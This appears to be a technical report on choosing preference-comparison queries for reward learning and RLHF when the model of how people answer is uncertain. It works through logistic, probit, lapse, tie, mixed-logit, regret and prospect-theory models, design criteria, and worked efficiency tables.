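# Robust experimental design for preference queries when the model of human answers is uncertain

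## How a model of human answers enters the choice of queries

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what a person wants by asking the person to compare options. The machine offers two or more possible behaviours, and the person picks the one they prefer. From many such choices, a program works out a reward, a number that rates how good each behaviour is. Roboticists use the method to adapt a robot to its owner's preferences. Developers of large language models use it to train chatbots on people's judgements of their replies, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback.

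Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so the choice of questions matters. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, estimates that well-chosen comparisons could save 80 percent of the annotation cost. Statisticians call the general problem experimental design and have worked on it since the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century. To choose informative measurements, an experimenter needs a model that predicts what each one would reveal. With preference questions, the measurement is a human answer, and the model is an assumption about how people answer. If that assumption is wrong, the experimenter can waste the budget on uninformative questions and learn a biased reward. Robust experimental design consists of methods for choosing questions when it is uncertain which model of human answers is right.

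### The query loop

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) uses the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Households differ in how fast they want the robot to move and how far they want it to stay from obstacles, so the robot has to ask. It shows its owner two ways of reaching for a plate, and the owner picks one.

A query is a set of two or more options from which a person picks the one they prefer. Each option has measurable features, here its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle. Researchers usually assume that an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The reward weights, written w, are unknown, and the purpose of the queries is to learn them.

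The system starts with a belief about w: a probability for every value that w might take. It picks a query, records the answer and revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

P(w | query, answer) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × P(w)

After the owner answers, the system raises the probability of the weights that made that answer likely and lowers the probability of the others. It then uses the revised belief to pick the next query, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Bıyık and colleagues choose one query at a time because planning the whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses the same loop outside robotics. Clinicians answer the queries, the weights describe how they trade off medical outcomes, and their free time sets the budget.

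The factor P(answer | query, w) is the response model, the assumed probability of each answer to a query given the reward weights w. The learner uses it to estimate how much each candidate query would reveal about w, and then to update its belief about w once the human answers. An error in the response model can therefore harm both the choice of queries and the interpretation of the answers.

### The logistic response model

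Most of this work relies on one response model. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952, while roboticists often speak of a Boltzmann or "noisily rational" person. Let x be the feature difference, the features of option A minus those of option B. Then the probability that the person picks A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·x))

Here w·x is the difference in reward between the two options, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly that difference drives the choice. If the options are equally good, p is one half. If β times the reward difference equals 1, the person picks the better option 73 percent of the time. This rises to 88 percent when the product is 2 and to above 99 percent when it is 5. A β close to zero describes someone who answers almost at random. For a query with more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is exp(β × its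 reward), divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options shown.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that answers under this model carry information only about differences in reward, because adding the same amount to the reward of every option leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. The weights w and β also enter the formula only as a product, so doubling β and halving w leaves every probability the same. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows the corresponding result for a single comparison, which cannot separate the reward difference from β. If β is the same for every query, more comparisons cannot separate the scale of w from β either. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, usually by setting β to 1 or fixing the length of w.

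### Fisher information and D-optimality

Fisher information measures how precisely the answers to a set of queries pin down the weights under a given response model. For the logistic model, and with β known, it is a matrix:

I(w) = β² Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The sum runs over the queries in the design, which specifies the queries and the share of the budget each receives. Each query contributes the product of p(1 − p) and the matrix x xᵀ. The first factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of the answer, which is greatest at a 50–50 split and zero when the answer is certain. The matrix x xᵀ records how strongly the options differ and in which features. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) illustrates the variance factor with a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either player.

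After many answers, the inverse of I(w) is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors. A matrix cannot rank designs, though, and the designer has to boil it down to one number. D-optimality uses the determinant. A D-optimal design maximises

det I(w)

which amounts to making the region of plausible weights, an ellipsoid, as small in volume as possible. A practical attraction, which Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, mention, is that the best design stays the same if somebody rescales the features, say from metres to feet.

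Researchers who study consumer choice usually report the same quantity as a D-error. Sándor and Wedel (2003), in *Differentiated Bayesian Conjoint Choice Designs*, define it as

D-error = det(I(w)⁻¹)^(1/k)

where k is the number of weights. The power 1/k puts the figure on a convenient scale: twice as many respondents halve the D-error.

A system that adds queries one at a time does not need to recompute the determinant for each one. Stanford's course materials give the increase in its logarithm from one more query. With β written out, this is log(1 + β² p(1 − p) xᵀΣx), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the current belief. A good query therefore has an uncertain answer and concerns a combination of features whose weights are still poorly known. Repeating a query adds less each time because Σ has already shrunk along x.

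Shen and colleagues extended this to language models by treating the last layer of a neural reward model as the weighted sum. They compared eight ways of scoring candidate queries on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical design criteria performed best and most consistently.

### Expected information gain

The other common criterion goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty that a query's answer will bring:

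EIG = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

H stands for Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E for the average over the answers that the response model predicts. An equivalent form is easier to read:

EIG = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

A query's score is the uncertainty about the answer under the current belief, minus the uncertainty that would remain even if w were known, which comes from the person's own indecision. A query scores well when the system cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

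Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with two hypothetical queries. In the first, the options tie whatever the weights are, so the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it due to the person, and the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0. In the second, half of the plausible weights make option A almost certain and the other half make option B almost certain, so the gain is close to 1 bit. An older criterion, volume removal, gives both queries the same score. It can lead a robot choosing among speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second to ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, and its optimal queries include ones with two identical options. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, users found the questions chosen by information gain easier, and fewer were needed to learn the reward.

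Information gain under a logistic model is still used to select queries. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to choose robot queries, but replaces the single β with a separate number for each feature and each query, to represent what the person is attending to. As a result, the selected trajectories differ mainly in the features that the comparisons are supposed to inform. The response model can also affect query selection in undesirable ways. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model with a constant noise parameter, which favours options that lie far apart, although people tend to be most confident at some intermediate distance.

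### The circular problem

Fisher information depends on p, which depends on w, so the designer must already know the weights to find the queries that best reveal them. Sándor and Wedel call this long-standing difficulty "a circular problem". *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model*, a 1995 thesis from Virginia Tech, notes that an experimenter who knew the parameters would not need the experiment.

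In a linear model with constant noise, the best design does not depend on w. Suppose the owner gave a numerical rating of how much better A is than B, equal to w·x plus an error of fixed variance σ². The Fisher information would then be Σ x xᵀ / σ², which does not contain w, so the designer could compute the best design before the first answer and never revise it. Shen and colleagues tested this criterion as well. It spreads the queries over the features without using any prediction of how people will choose.

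Choice data depend on the unknown in a second way, because the factor p(1 − p) comes from the logistic curve. If the probability of picking A is some other function F of u = βw·x, the factor becomes F′(u)² / [F(u)(1 − F(u))], where F′ is the slope of the curve. With a different curve, different queries are best, even if the designer has the weights exactly right.

### One feature, worked through

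The smallest case makes this concrete. Let speed be the only feature that matters, so that x is the difference in speed between two options and w is the reward of one extra metre per second. Write u = βwx. The information that one query gives about w is

β²x² p(1 − p) = h(u) / w², where h(u) = u² p(1 − p)

For any given w, then, the best query is the one that makes h(u) largest.

| u | Chance of picking the better option | h(u) | Share of the maximum |
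|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.420 | 96% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.407 | 93% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 64% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 20% |

Setting the derivative of h to zero gives u·tanh(u/2) = 2, so u ≈ 2.40. At this value, p ≈ 0.92 and h ≈ 0.439, so the best query under this criterion is one on which the person picks the better option about eleven times in twelve. Using closer choices, with u = 0.5, would require more than seven times as many queries for the same precision.

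This differs from the advice in Stanford's course materials to measure where uncertainty is highest, at p = 0.5, because that advice comes from the Rasch model of test-taking, in which a pupil's ability is added to the easiness of an exam question. The advice is correct for that model and for estimating the reward difference between two particular options, about which, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes, one answer carries the most information near a 50–50 split. But w is a reward difference *per unit of feature difference*, and pulling the options apart by x multiplies the information about w by x², much as surveyors measure the slope of a hill more accurately from two points far apart than from two side by side. If the options are too far apart, however, everybody gives the same answer. The two effects balance at 2.40, which fits the recommendation of Shen and colleagues to compare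 pairs with moderate reward differences.

Ties are more informative when there are several features. With only one feature, a tie means that the options are nearly identical or that the feature hardly matters. Options with several features can tie even when they differ a great deal. For example, a fast movement that stays well clear of the table edge may be worth exactly as much to the owner as a slow one that skims it. Both answers to that query are equally likely, and the owner's choice provides much information about how they trade speed against clearance, but none about the overall size of the weights.

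Because the best spacing depends on the unknown βw, a wrong guess increases the number of queries needed. Suppose the designer guesses that βw is 1 and spaces the options 2.4 metres per second apart. If the true value is 2, then u is 4.8, and the design needs about 2.4 times as many queries as the best design for that value. If the true value is one half, it needs about 1.7 times as many.

### Why information gain can pick a different query

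Fisher information measures precision near one value of w, whereas expected information gain accounts for the whole belief about w. The two criteria give nearly the same best query when the belief is narrow (close to u = 2.40 in the one-feature case), but can give different ones when the belief is broad.

Suppose the robot's designer knows that β is 1 and that w is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the owner either clearly likes speed or clearly dislikes it. The Fisher criterion is highest at a difference of 2.4 for both values, so averaging it over the two changes nothing. Yet a query with that difference yields only 0.59 bits, because the owner will pick the option they like less one time in twelve. A difference of 5 yields 0.94 bits, and larger differences come closer still to a full bit. An almost infallible answer is best here because the query only has to distinguish between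 two distant values. The same query would be poor at measuring w to the second decimal place.

A predicted 50–50 split can thus mean either that the owner is torn or that the owner has a clear preference that the system cannot predict. Information gain distinguishes these cases, unlike a Fisher criterion that uses a single best guess for p. The distinction matters most early in the loop, when that guess is poor.

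### Designs that average over the weights

A crude way out of the circle is to fix w at a best guess, a so-called local design, and perhaps to repeat the exercise after each batch of answers. A better one is to average over what w might be. Sándor and Wedel (2001), in *Designing Conjoint Choice Experiments Using Managers' Prior Beliefs*, asked managers what they expected consumers to want and how sure they were, turned the replies into a prior distribution, and minimised the D-error averaged over it:

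average D-error = ∫ det(I(w)⁻¹)^(1/k) π(w) dw

Here π(w) is the prior. In practice, a computer draws many values of w from it (the 2001 study used 1,000) and averages the D-error of a candidate design over the draws. It then repeatedly alters the design, keeping the changes that lower this average. The resulting designs were substantially more efficient than standard ones over a wide range of true weights.

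Huan and colleagues describe a related criterion that Kathryn Chaloner and Isabella Verdinelli set out in 1995. The designer maximises the average of log det(I(w) + Γ⁻¹), where Γ is the covariance matrix of the prior. Adding Γ⁻¹ treats the designer's prior knowledge as if it were data. Huan and colleagues warn that this criterion approximates the belief after the experiment with a normal distribution, which can be very inaccurate when the model is strongly nonlinear. Expected information gain doesn't need this approximation but takes more computation.

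How well averaging works depends on the prior. In their 2003 paper, Sándor and Wedel gave respondents several different designs instead of one, each built from its own draws of w. In a simulation with three attributes at three levels and a narrow prior, this cut the number of respondents needed by 5 to 15 percent when the true weights were near the assumed ones, and by 35 to 55 percent when they were far away. Much of the larger saving reflects how badly a single design does when its prior is too narrow.

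All these averages are over w, and they use the same logistic formula for every draw. A wider prior on the weights therefore does not protect against an error in the formula.

### What the designer does not know

The designer faces three kinds of uncertainty, the first of which is about the reward weights. The queries are meant to reduce this uncertainty, and ordinary Bayesian design handles it well, either by averaging D-error or by using expected information gain.

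The designer may also not know which response model is true. The owner might follow the logistic curve, or might sometimes press a button without looking. Statisticians call the situation "M-closed" if the designer can list the candidate models and is confident that the list includes the true one. The designer can then place a prior over the models as well as the weights, and use the answers to update their beliefs about which model is true.

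The true model may also be missing from the list. The listed models are then misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces how the owner really answers. The belief will still narrow as answers come in, and applying Bayes' rule does not reveal that it is narrowing around the wrong weights. A prior over the listed models does not help either, because it assigns all the probability to false models.

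Bayesian averaging accounts for uncertainty about the weights. The rest of this report covers what to do when several response models are plausible, and when all of them may be wrong.

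## Listing the response models that might be true

A designer must list the possible response models before averaging over them or guarding against the worst of them. The usual alternatives to the logistic model change the shape of the noise, allow for careless answers, add an "about equal" button, let people differ from one another, or change how people compare options. Some of these changes move the best query a long way, while others hardly move it. In the one-feature example, where u = βwx, the logistic model puts the best query at u = 2.40, which serves as a baseline for comparison.

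### Logistic and probit noise

Most choice models are random-utility models. The person perceives each option's reward plus a random error, and picks the option with the higher total. The distribution of the errors determines the answer curve. Errors from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, produce the logistic model, and normally distributed errors produce the probit model:

p = Φ(κu)

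Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ is a constant that sets the units. In both models, mistakes come from noisy perception and become rarer as the reward difference grows. The models differ only in how quickly mistakes become rare.

Researchers often choose between the two for convenience. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which describes a system that finds the language model a user likes best, uses probit because normal errors are easy to combine with the system's Gaussian prior over rewards. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) develops an estimation algorithm for a large class of error distributions, along with a Bayesian rule for choosing whom to ask next.

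For a fair comparison, the logistic and normal curves should have the same slope at u = 0. Their slopes there are 0.25 and 0.399, so κ = 0.25/0.399 = 0.627. The table gives the chance that the person picks the *worse* option, and includes a model with lapses for later use.

| u | Logistic | Probit, slope matched | Logistic with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.5% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 10.5% | 15.7% |
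| 3 | 4.7% | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.09% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.008% | 5.2% |

The logistic and probit curves are never more than 1.8 percentage points apart, but the ratio between their predicted mistake rates becomes very large in the tails. At u = 6, the predicted rate is one mistake in 400 answers under the logistic model and one in 12,000 under the probit model.

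The difference between the logistic and probit models is negligible for choosing queries. The best probit query is at u = 2.51, and using either model's best query when the other model is true requires less than 1 percent more queries. The difference matters slightly more if the designer must also estimate a habit of favouring whichever option comes first. *Efficient initial designs for binary response data* lists the best pairs of points for that case. They lie where the chances of a given answer are 18 and 82 percent under the logistic model, and 13 and 87 percent under probit. Using one model's pair when the other model is true requires 2 to 3 percent more queries.

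Other curves can do more damage. *Optimal Designs for 2^k Factorial Experiments with Binary Response* (2011) found similar performance under logistic and probit curves, but an evenly spread design that was 99.99 percent efficient under the logistic curve was only 89.6 percent efficient under the asymmetric "complementary log-log" curve. That curve cannot describe preference queries unless the order of presentation matters, because swapping the two options must otherwise turn p into 1 − p. A straight line meets this condition. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested algorithms that learn behaviour from preferences, and most of those that assumed a logistic curve did significantly worse when the true curve was linear. A line with the same slope as the logistic curve at u = 0 reaches certainty at u = 2, so the most informative queries lie just short of that point, and everyone gives the same answer at 2.40,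 the best spacing under the logistic model.

### Lapses

Sometimes people press a button without looking. If the lapse rate is λ and a lapsing person picks either option with equal probability, then

p = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−u)) + λ/2

The chance of picking the better option never exceeds 1 − λ/2, however far apart the options are. With a lapse rate λ of 10 percent, the best query shifts from u = 2.40 to about u = 1.96, and even then the designer needs 1.6 times as many queries as with an attentive person. Easy queries lose the most. For example, a query at u = 4 gives 64 percent of the maximum information possible under the logistic model, but only 24 percent of the maximum possible under this one.

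Lapses also distort how a learner interprets answers. If the owner slips on a query with u = 6, a learner that assumes no lapses gives that answer a probability of 1 in 400 and changes its belief sharply. A learner that allows for lapses gives it a probability of 1 in 19 and barely changes its belief. The probit model is the worst of the three here, so the choice of noise curve can matter a good deal when people are careless, even if it makes no difference when they are attentive.

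### An "about equal" answer

Some interfaces let the person decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues add this answer to their robot queries by assuming that the person cannot perceive small reward differences:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − u))
P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + u))
P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The threshold δ is the smallest difference a person can perceive, and setting it to zero reduces the formula to the logistic model. The formula is a version of one Rao and Kupper published in 1967. With δ = 1, the value in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, a person comparing two equally good options answers "about equal" 46 percent of the time.

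Including the button changes both the best query and the number of queries needed. If δ is known to be 1, the best spacing is about u = 2.8, and the designer needs 44 percent fewer queries than if the same person had to break every tie by tossing a coin. The reduction is smaller when δ is unknown, because the threshold then no longer provides a known scale for measuring the weights. In the simulations, the button also consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

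A second tie model, due to Davidson, makes a different claim about large differences. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) set the two side by side. In the notation used here, Davidson's version is

P(A) = exp(u/2) / (exp(u/2) + exp(−u/2) + ν)

where ν governs how common ties are. If ν = 1.72, equal options again tie 46 percent of the time, but at u = 4 Davidson's model still predicts 19 percent ties and Rao and Kupper's only 4 percent.

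This matters when analysts discard ties, as they often do. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) discards them when analysing human comparisons of chatbots, and finds that ties concentrate in comparisons between closely matched chatbots. Discarding ties is harmless under Davidson's model, because the probability of choosing A over B among the remaining answers is exactly logistic in the reward difference. Under Rao and Kupper's model with δ = 1, it makes a true reward difference of 1 appear to be 1.43.

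If the interface has no button for a tie, people who see no difference must still pick an option. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) works out what happens if they pick at random. The resulting choice probability simplifies to the average of two logistic curves, one shifted by δ and the other by −δ. A learner that fits a single logistic curve then underestimates every reward difference. With δ = 1, for example, it estimates a difference of 1 as 0.80 and a difference of 3 as 2.61. It still ranks each pair of options correctly, and once the slopes are matched, the averaged curve is about as close to the logistic curve as the probit curve is.

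### Weights that vary between people

The models so far describe one person. When a designer pools answers from many people, their weights may differ. The mixed logit model averages the logistic formula over a population:

P(answer) = ∫ P(answer | w) g(w) dw

Here g(w) is the distribution of weights among people. Rose, Scarpa and Bliemer (2009), in *Incorporating model uncertainty into the generation of efficient stated choice experiments*, distinguish two versions. In one, each person keeps the same weights throughout, so the probability of a person's whole sequence of answers is

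P(sequence) = ∫ P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × … × g(w) dw

In the other version, people draw new weights for every query, and the designer averages over the weights separately for each answer. The two versions give different covariance matrices for the estimates, and so different efficient designs. But if everyone answers only one query, the formulas are the same, and no amount of data can distinguish stable disagreement between people from changes in each person's weights between queries.

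For a robot with one owner, the first version adds nothing new, because g(w) serves as the prior. It matters a great deal when answers are pooled across people. Suppose half the population likes speed and half dislikes it equally. Answers to each query then split 50–50, and a single logistic model fitted to them gives speed a weight of zero. Or suppose the weight on speed is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. As the difference in speed between the options grows, the share choosing the faster one levels off at 84 percent, because the other 16 percent prefer the slower one. A lapse rate of 32 percent produces the same ceiling. Telling the two explanations apart takes several queries per person, because people with unusual tastes keep choosing the slow option, while lapses are spread across everyone.

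Disagreement of this kind looks common. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies, and the two groups picked opposite winners on 29.8 percent of items. Some of these reversals must be noise, since each group judged each item only twice. Both groups also ranked the six chatbots in the same order, but a reward model learns from individual items. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the score from a single logistic model fitted to pooled answers depends on whom the designer sampled and how, so it does not recover a neutral human preference.

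Mixed logit is also a useful catch-all. McFadden and Train (2000) proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, it can approximate the choice probabilities of any random-utility model as closely as desired. The theorem does not specify which distribution g to use, and there may be too little data to estimate it. However, McFadden and Train cite simulations in which models with a handful of groups, each with its own weights, captured quite complex differences in taste.

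### Regret

Every model above assumes that an option's reward does not depend on the other options offered. Random regret minimisation drops this assumption. *A New Model of Random Regret Minimization* (Chorus, 2010) supposes that people compare each option with every alternative, feature by feature, and feel regret wherever the alternative is better. They then choose the option with the least total regret, subject to the usual logistic noise.

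van Cranenburgh and Collins (2019), in *New software tools for creating stated choice experimental designs*, use a piecewise-linear version, which represents the strongest aversion to regret that the framework allows. The regret of option i is

R(i) = Σ max(0, wₘ (xⱼₘ − xᵢₘ))

with the sum running over all other options j and all features m. Being worse on a feature adds regret, but being better on it subtracts nothing, so a strength need not make up for a weakness.

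With two options, this model gives exactly the same answers as ordinary utility. Write aₘ = wₘ(x_Aₘ − x_Bₘ) for A's advantage on feature m. Then B's regret is the sum of max(0, aₘ), and A's regret is the sum of max(0, −aₘ). For any number a, max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a, so

R(B) − R(A) = Σ aₘ = w·x

This is the reward difference that enters the logistic formula. Chorus's original model replaces max(0, a) with the smooth function ln(1 + exp(a)), and the same cancellation occurs. So no number of pairwise queries can distinguish a regret model from a utility model.

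With a third option, the logistic and regret models make different predictions. Chorus considers three options with two equally important features, scoring (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). Their utilities are equal, so the logistic model gives each a third of the choices. The regret models give the compromise, (1.5, 1.5), a larger share because it is never far behind on either feature. Its share is 37 percent under the smooth model and 45 percent under the piecewise-linear one with the same weights. Van Cranenburgh and Collins report that fitted regret weights tend to be smaller, by a factor of roughly 2/J when there are J options. Applying that factor lowers the 45 percent to 41. The best queries also change because they need to include compromises, and designs for the regret model rely on this.

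### Risky options

If the options have uncertain outcomes, the list needs a model of how people handle probabilities. Expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability q and adds up the results. In cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and replace the probabilities with distorted weights. For a single possible loss, the weight is

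d(q) = q^γ / (q^γ + (1 − q)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses and found that losses counted 2.25 times as much as gains. At that γ, a 1 percent risk is weighted as if it were 4 percent, and a 50 percent risk as if it were 45 percent.

A query might offer the owner a fast movement that has a 1 percent chance of breaking the plate. If the time saved and the expected loss from breakage are each worth one unit of reward (with β = 1), expected utility predicts a 50–50 split between accepting and refusing. The distorted probability alone raises the perceived loss to four units, so the owner would refuse the fast movement 95 percent of the time.

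If the risk is 1 percent in every query, a learner that assumes expected utility would fit the answers perfectly but rate a broken plate as four times as bad as the owner does. The answers depend only on the product of d(q) and the badness of a broken plate, so the designer has to vary q to separate the two.

### The overall size of the weights

Two models that differ only in β are often equivalent, because only the product of β and w affects the answers. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) derives this from the fact that multiplying the utilities and the random errors by the same positive constant never changes which option has the highest total. We therefore can't tell a consistent person with mild preferences from an erratic person with strong ones by their answers.

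Listing "β = 1" and "β = 3" as separate models makes sense only if something else fixes the size of w. Bıyık and colleagues simulate people whose weight vectors all have length 1, so β is a separate unknown. Relative values of β are also meaningful when two people share the same w, because their answers can show that one is, say, three times as consistent as the other.

The piecewise-linear regret model also depends only on the product of β and w, since max(0, ca) = c·max(0, a) for any positive c. The smooth version depends on more than this product. *New insights on random regret minimization models* (van Cranenburgh, Guevara and Chorus, 2015) showed that the size of the smooth version's weights determines how much regret aversion it implies, so rescaling them changes the assumed behaviour.

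### Pruning the list

A long list costs computation, and it spreads the design over distinctions that may not matter. The query format decides much of what can go:

1. Fix the number of options per query, the answers on offer, the number of queries per person and the range of any probabilities.
2. For each pair of models, check whether one can reproduce the other's answer probabilities on every query in that format, or come so close that the budget could not reveal the difference.
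3. If it can, fit both to the same answers and compare how they rank the behaviours that the machine will choose between. If the rankings agree, keep whichever model is easier to compute.
4. If the rankings differ, keep both models and change the format if possible.

Step 4 covers the dangerous cases, because the data will never warn the designer of the error. Applied to the rivals above, with the logistic model as the reference, the procedure gives:

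| Rival | What would separate it from the logistic model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | Hundreds of answers to easy queries | Drop |
| Lapses | Easy queries with an obvious better option | Keep |
| "About equal" | Offering the button | Keep if offered; otherwise usually drop |
| Mixed logit | Several queries per person | Keep if pooling answers |
| Regret | Three or more options | Drop for pairs; keep for larger queries |
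| Prospect theory | Risks of several sizes | Keep if options are risky |

The decision on regret has an exception when the machine must predict which of many options a person will choose. Pairwise answers yield the same w under the utility and regret models, and w ranks any two options the same way under both. But the two models can predict different choices from a set of many options, so in this case the designer should use larger queries.

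### Setting the weights on the models

The designer must give each remaining model a weight, which is their probability that it is true. Van Cranenburgh and Collins recommend taking the weights from pilot surveys or the literature, and using equal weights if neither provides evidence for one model over the others.

Published comparisons support giving regret and utility models roughly equal weights. *Random Regret Minimization for consumer choice modeling* (Chorus, van Cranenburgh and Dekker, 2014) collected 43 comparisons from 21 publications. Regret fitted significantly better in 15, utility fitted significantly better in 15, and the other 13 were statistical ties. The differences in fit were nearly always small, but the predictions could still differ. In one study of company cars, the forecast market shares differed by more than five percentage points in 26 percent of cases. Regret tended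 to do better when people found a choice difficult or important, or expected to have to defend it. That would justify giving regret some extra weight when, for example, clinicians are choosing between treatments, though most of the evidence comes from hypothetical transport choices.

A pilot updates these weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(pilot answers | model)

The last factor is the probability of the answers, averaged over the model's prior on its parameters. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements for estimating how strongly people prefer one chatbot to another, and a pilot of that size can also detect lapses. Suppose the owner answers 40 queries with u near 5 and gets three wrong. Those answers are about 89 times as probable with a 10 percent lapse rate as with none, so if the two models start with equal weights, the model with lapses ends up with 99 percent.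 If the owner made no mistakes, the model without lapses would end up with 88 percent. Telling logistic from probit at u = 3 would take about 500 answers to reach typical odds of ten to one, even if the designer knew w exactly. The designer can separate models with fewer answers by choosing queries for that purpose.

Pilot estimates do not always carry over to the main study. Van Cranenburgh and Collins warn that regret weights depend on the number of options and the range of their features, so the pilot should use the same format as the main study. Giving a plausible model zero weight after a small pilot is also unwise, because Bayes' rule can never raise that weight again.

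The pilot should include a few overlapping pairs to check for cycles. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four replies in which b beats d 98 percent of the time, d beats c 94 percent and c beats b 64 percent. A person with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of these three preferences, so in a population of such people the percentages could not add up to more than 200. Here they add up to more than 250, which rules out even a mixed logit. In the same example, the average log-odds in comparisons between two groups of replies favour the first group, but the best-fitting logistic model gives that group the lower mean reward.

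## Measuring the loss from designing for the wrong model

Two models can predict different answers and still call for nearly the same queries, as the logistic and probit models do. Before collecting any answers, a designer can check how much each disagreement between models matters by building a cross-efficiency table. For each model's best design, the table gives the number of extra queries that design would need if another model were true.

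### From efficiency to extra queries

The efficiency of a design under a given model is the D-error of the best design for that model, divided by the D-error of the design in use. Doubling the number of queries halves the D-error, so

query multiplier = 1 / efficiency

A design with efficiency 0.8 needs 1.25 times as many queries as the best design for the same precision, and one with efficiency 0.5 needs twice as many.

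Papers often report precision in other units. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of queries, so a design whose standard errors are 20 percent too large needs 1.2² = 1.44 times as many queries. If a paper gives the determinant of the covariance matrix without the power 1/k, where k is the number of weights, the reader has to take the kth root. With five weights, a determinant 32 times too large means the design needs twice as many queries.

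The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose plausible parameter values for each model, ideally by fitting all the models to the same pilot answers.
2. Find the best design for each model, using the same budget and the same pool of possible queries.
3. Compute the D-error of every design under every model, with one row per design and one column per true model.
4. Within each column, divide the D-error of that model's own best design by each entry to get the efficiency, and take the reciprocal.

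It is worth adding a row for randomly chosen queries, which shows whether optimising the design was worth the trouble.

Step 4 works within columns because D-errors under different models are not comparable. For example, the software of van Cranenburgh and Collins produced a D-error of 0.042 for a design built for the regret model alone, and an average D-error of 0.063 for a design built for regret and utility together. The 50 percent difference doesn't measure the extra queries needed to cover both models, because the second figure includes the D-error under the utility model, which has its own best achievable value, and assumes smaller regret weights.

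### The table for two values of β

Suppose again that the robot's owner cares only about speed, with w = 1, and answers according to the logistic model. The designer does not know whether β is 1 or 2. The best query has βwx = 2.40, so the options should differ by 2.40 metres per second if β is 1 and by 1.20 if β is 2. A query's efficiency is its information divided by the maximum, h(βwx)/0.439.

| Query designed for | Difference in speed | Efficiency if β = 1 | Efficiency if β = 2 |
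|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.40 | 100% (1 × the queries) | 42% (2.35 ×) |
| β = 2 | 1.20 | 58% (1.72 ×) | 100% (1 ×) |

The 42 percent is h(4.80)/0.439, and the 58 percent is h(1.20)/0.439. If the best design needed 100 queries, the first wrong design would need 235 and the second would need 172. The first makes the choices too easy for an owner whose β is 2, and the second puts the options too close together for an owner whose β is 1.

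The same figures apply if the designer knows β and misjudges w by a factor of two, since only the product βw matters. A system that revises w after each answer will therefore correct much of the error. The answers are more decisive than it predicted, so it raises w and moves the options closer together. It cannot do this if it holds β at a default value and also fixes the length of the weight vector.

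### Errors that compound

The next table gives query multipliers for an owner who also lapses on 10 percent of queries, assuming the analyst knows this rate when fitting the answers. The rate is realistic, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues that assumed completely random answers in 10 percent of cases.

| Query designed for | True β = 1 | True β = 2 | True β = 1, lapses | True β = 2, lapses |
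|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (x = 2.40) | 1 | 2.35 | 1.09 | 11.9 |
| β = 2 (x = 1.20) | 1.72 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| β = 1, lapses (x = 1.96) | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1 | 3.77 |
| β = 2, lapses (x = 0.98) | 2.30 | 1.06 | 1.83 | 1 |

A designer who ignores lapses but has the right β needs 9 percent more queries. One who assumes that β is 1 when it is 2 needs 2.35 times as many if there are no lapses. A designer who makes both errors needs 11.9 times as many, far more than the factor of about 2.6 from multiplying the two separate losses. At a spacing of 2.40, an owner with β = 2 makes a genuine mistake less than 1 percent of the time, and these mistakes carry most of the information about w. Lapses add wrong answers on 5 percent of queries, which outnumber the genuine mistakes and obscure them.

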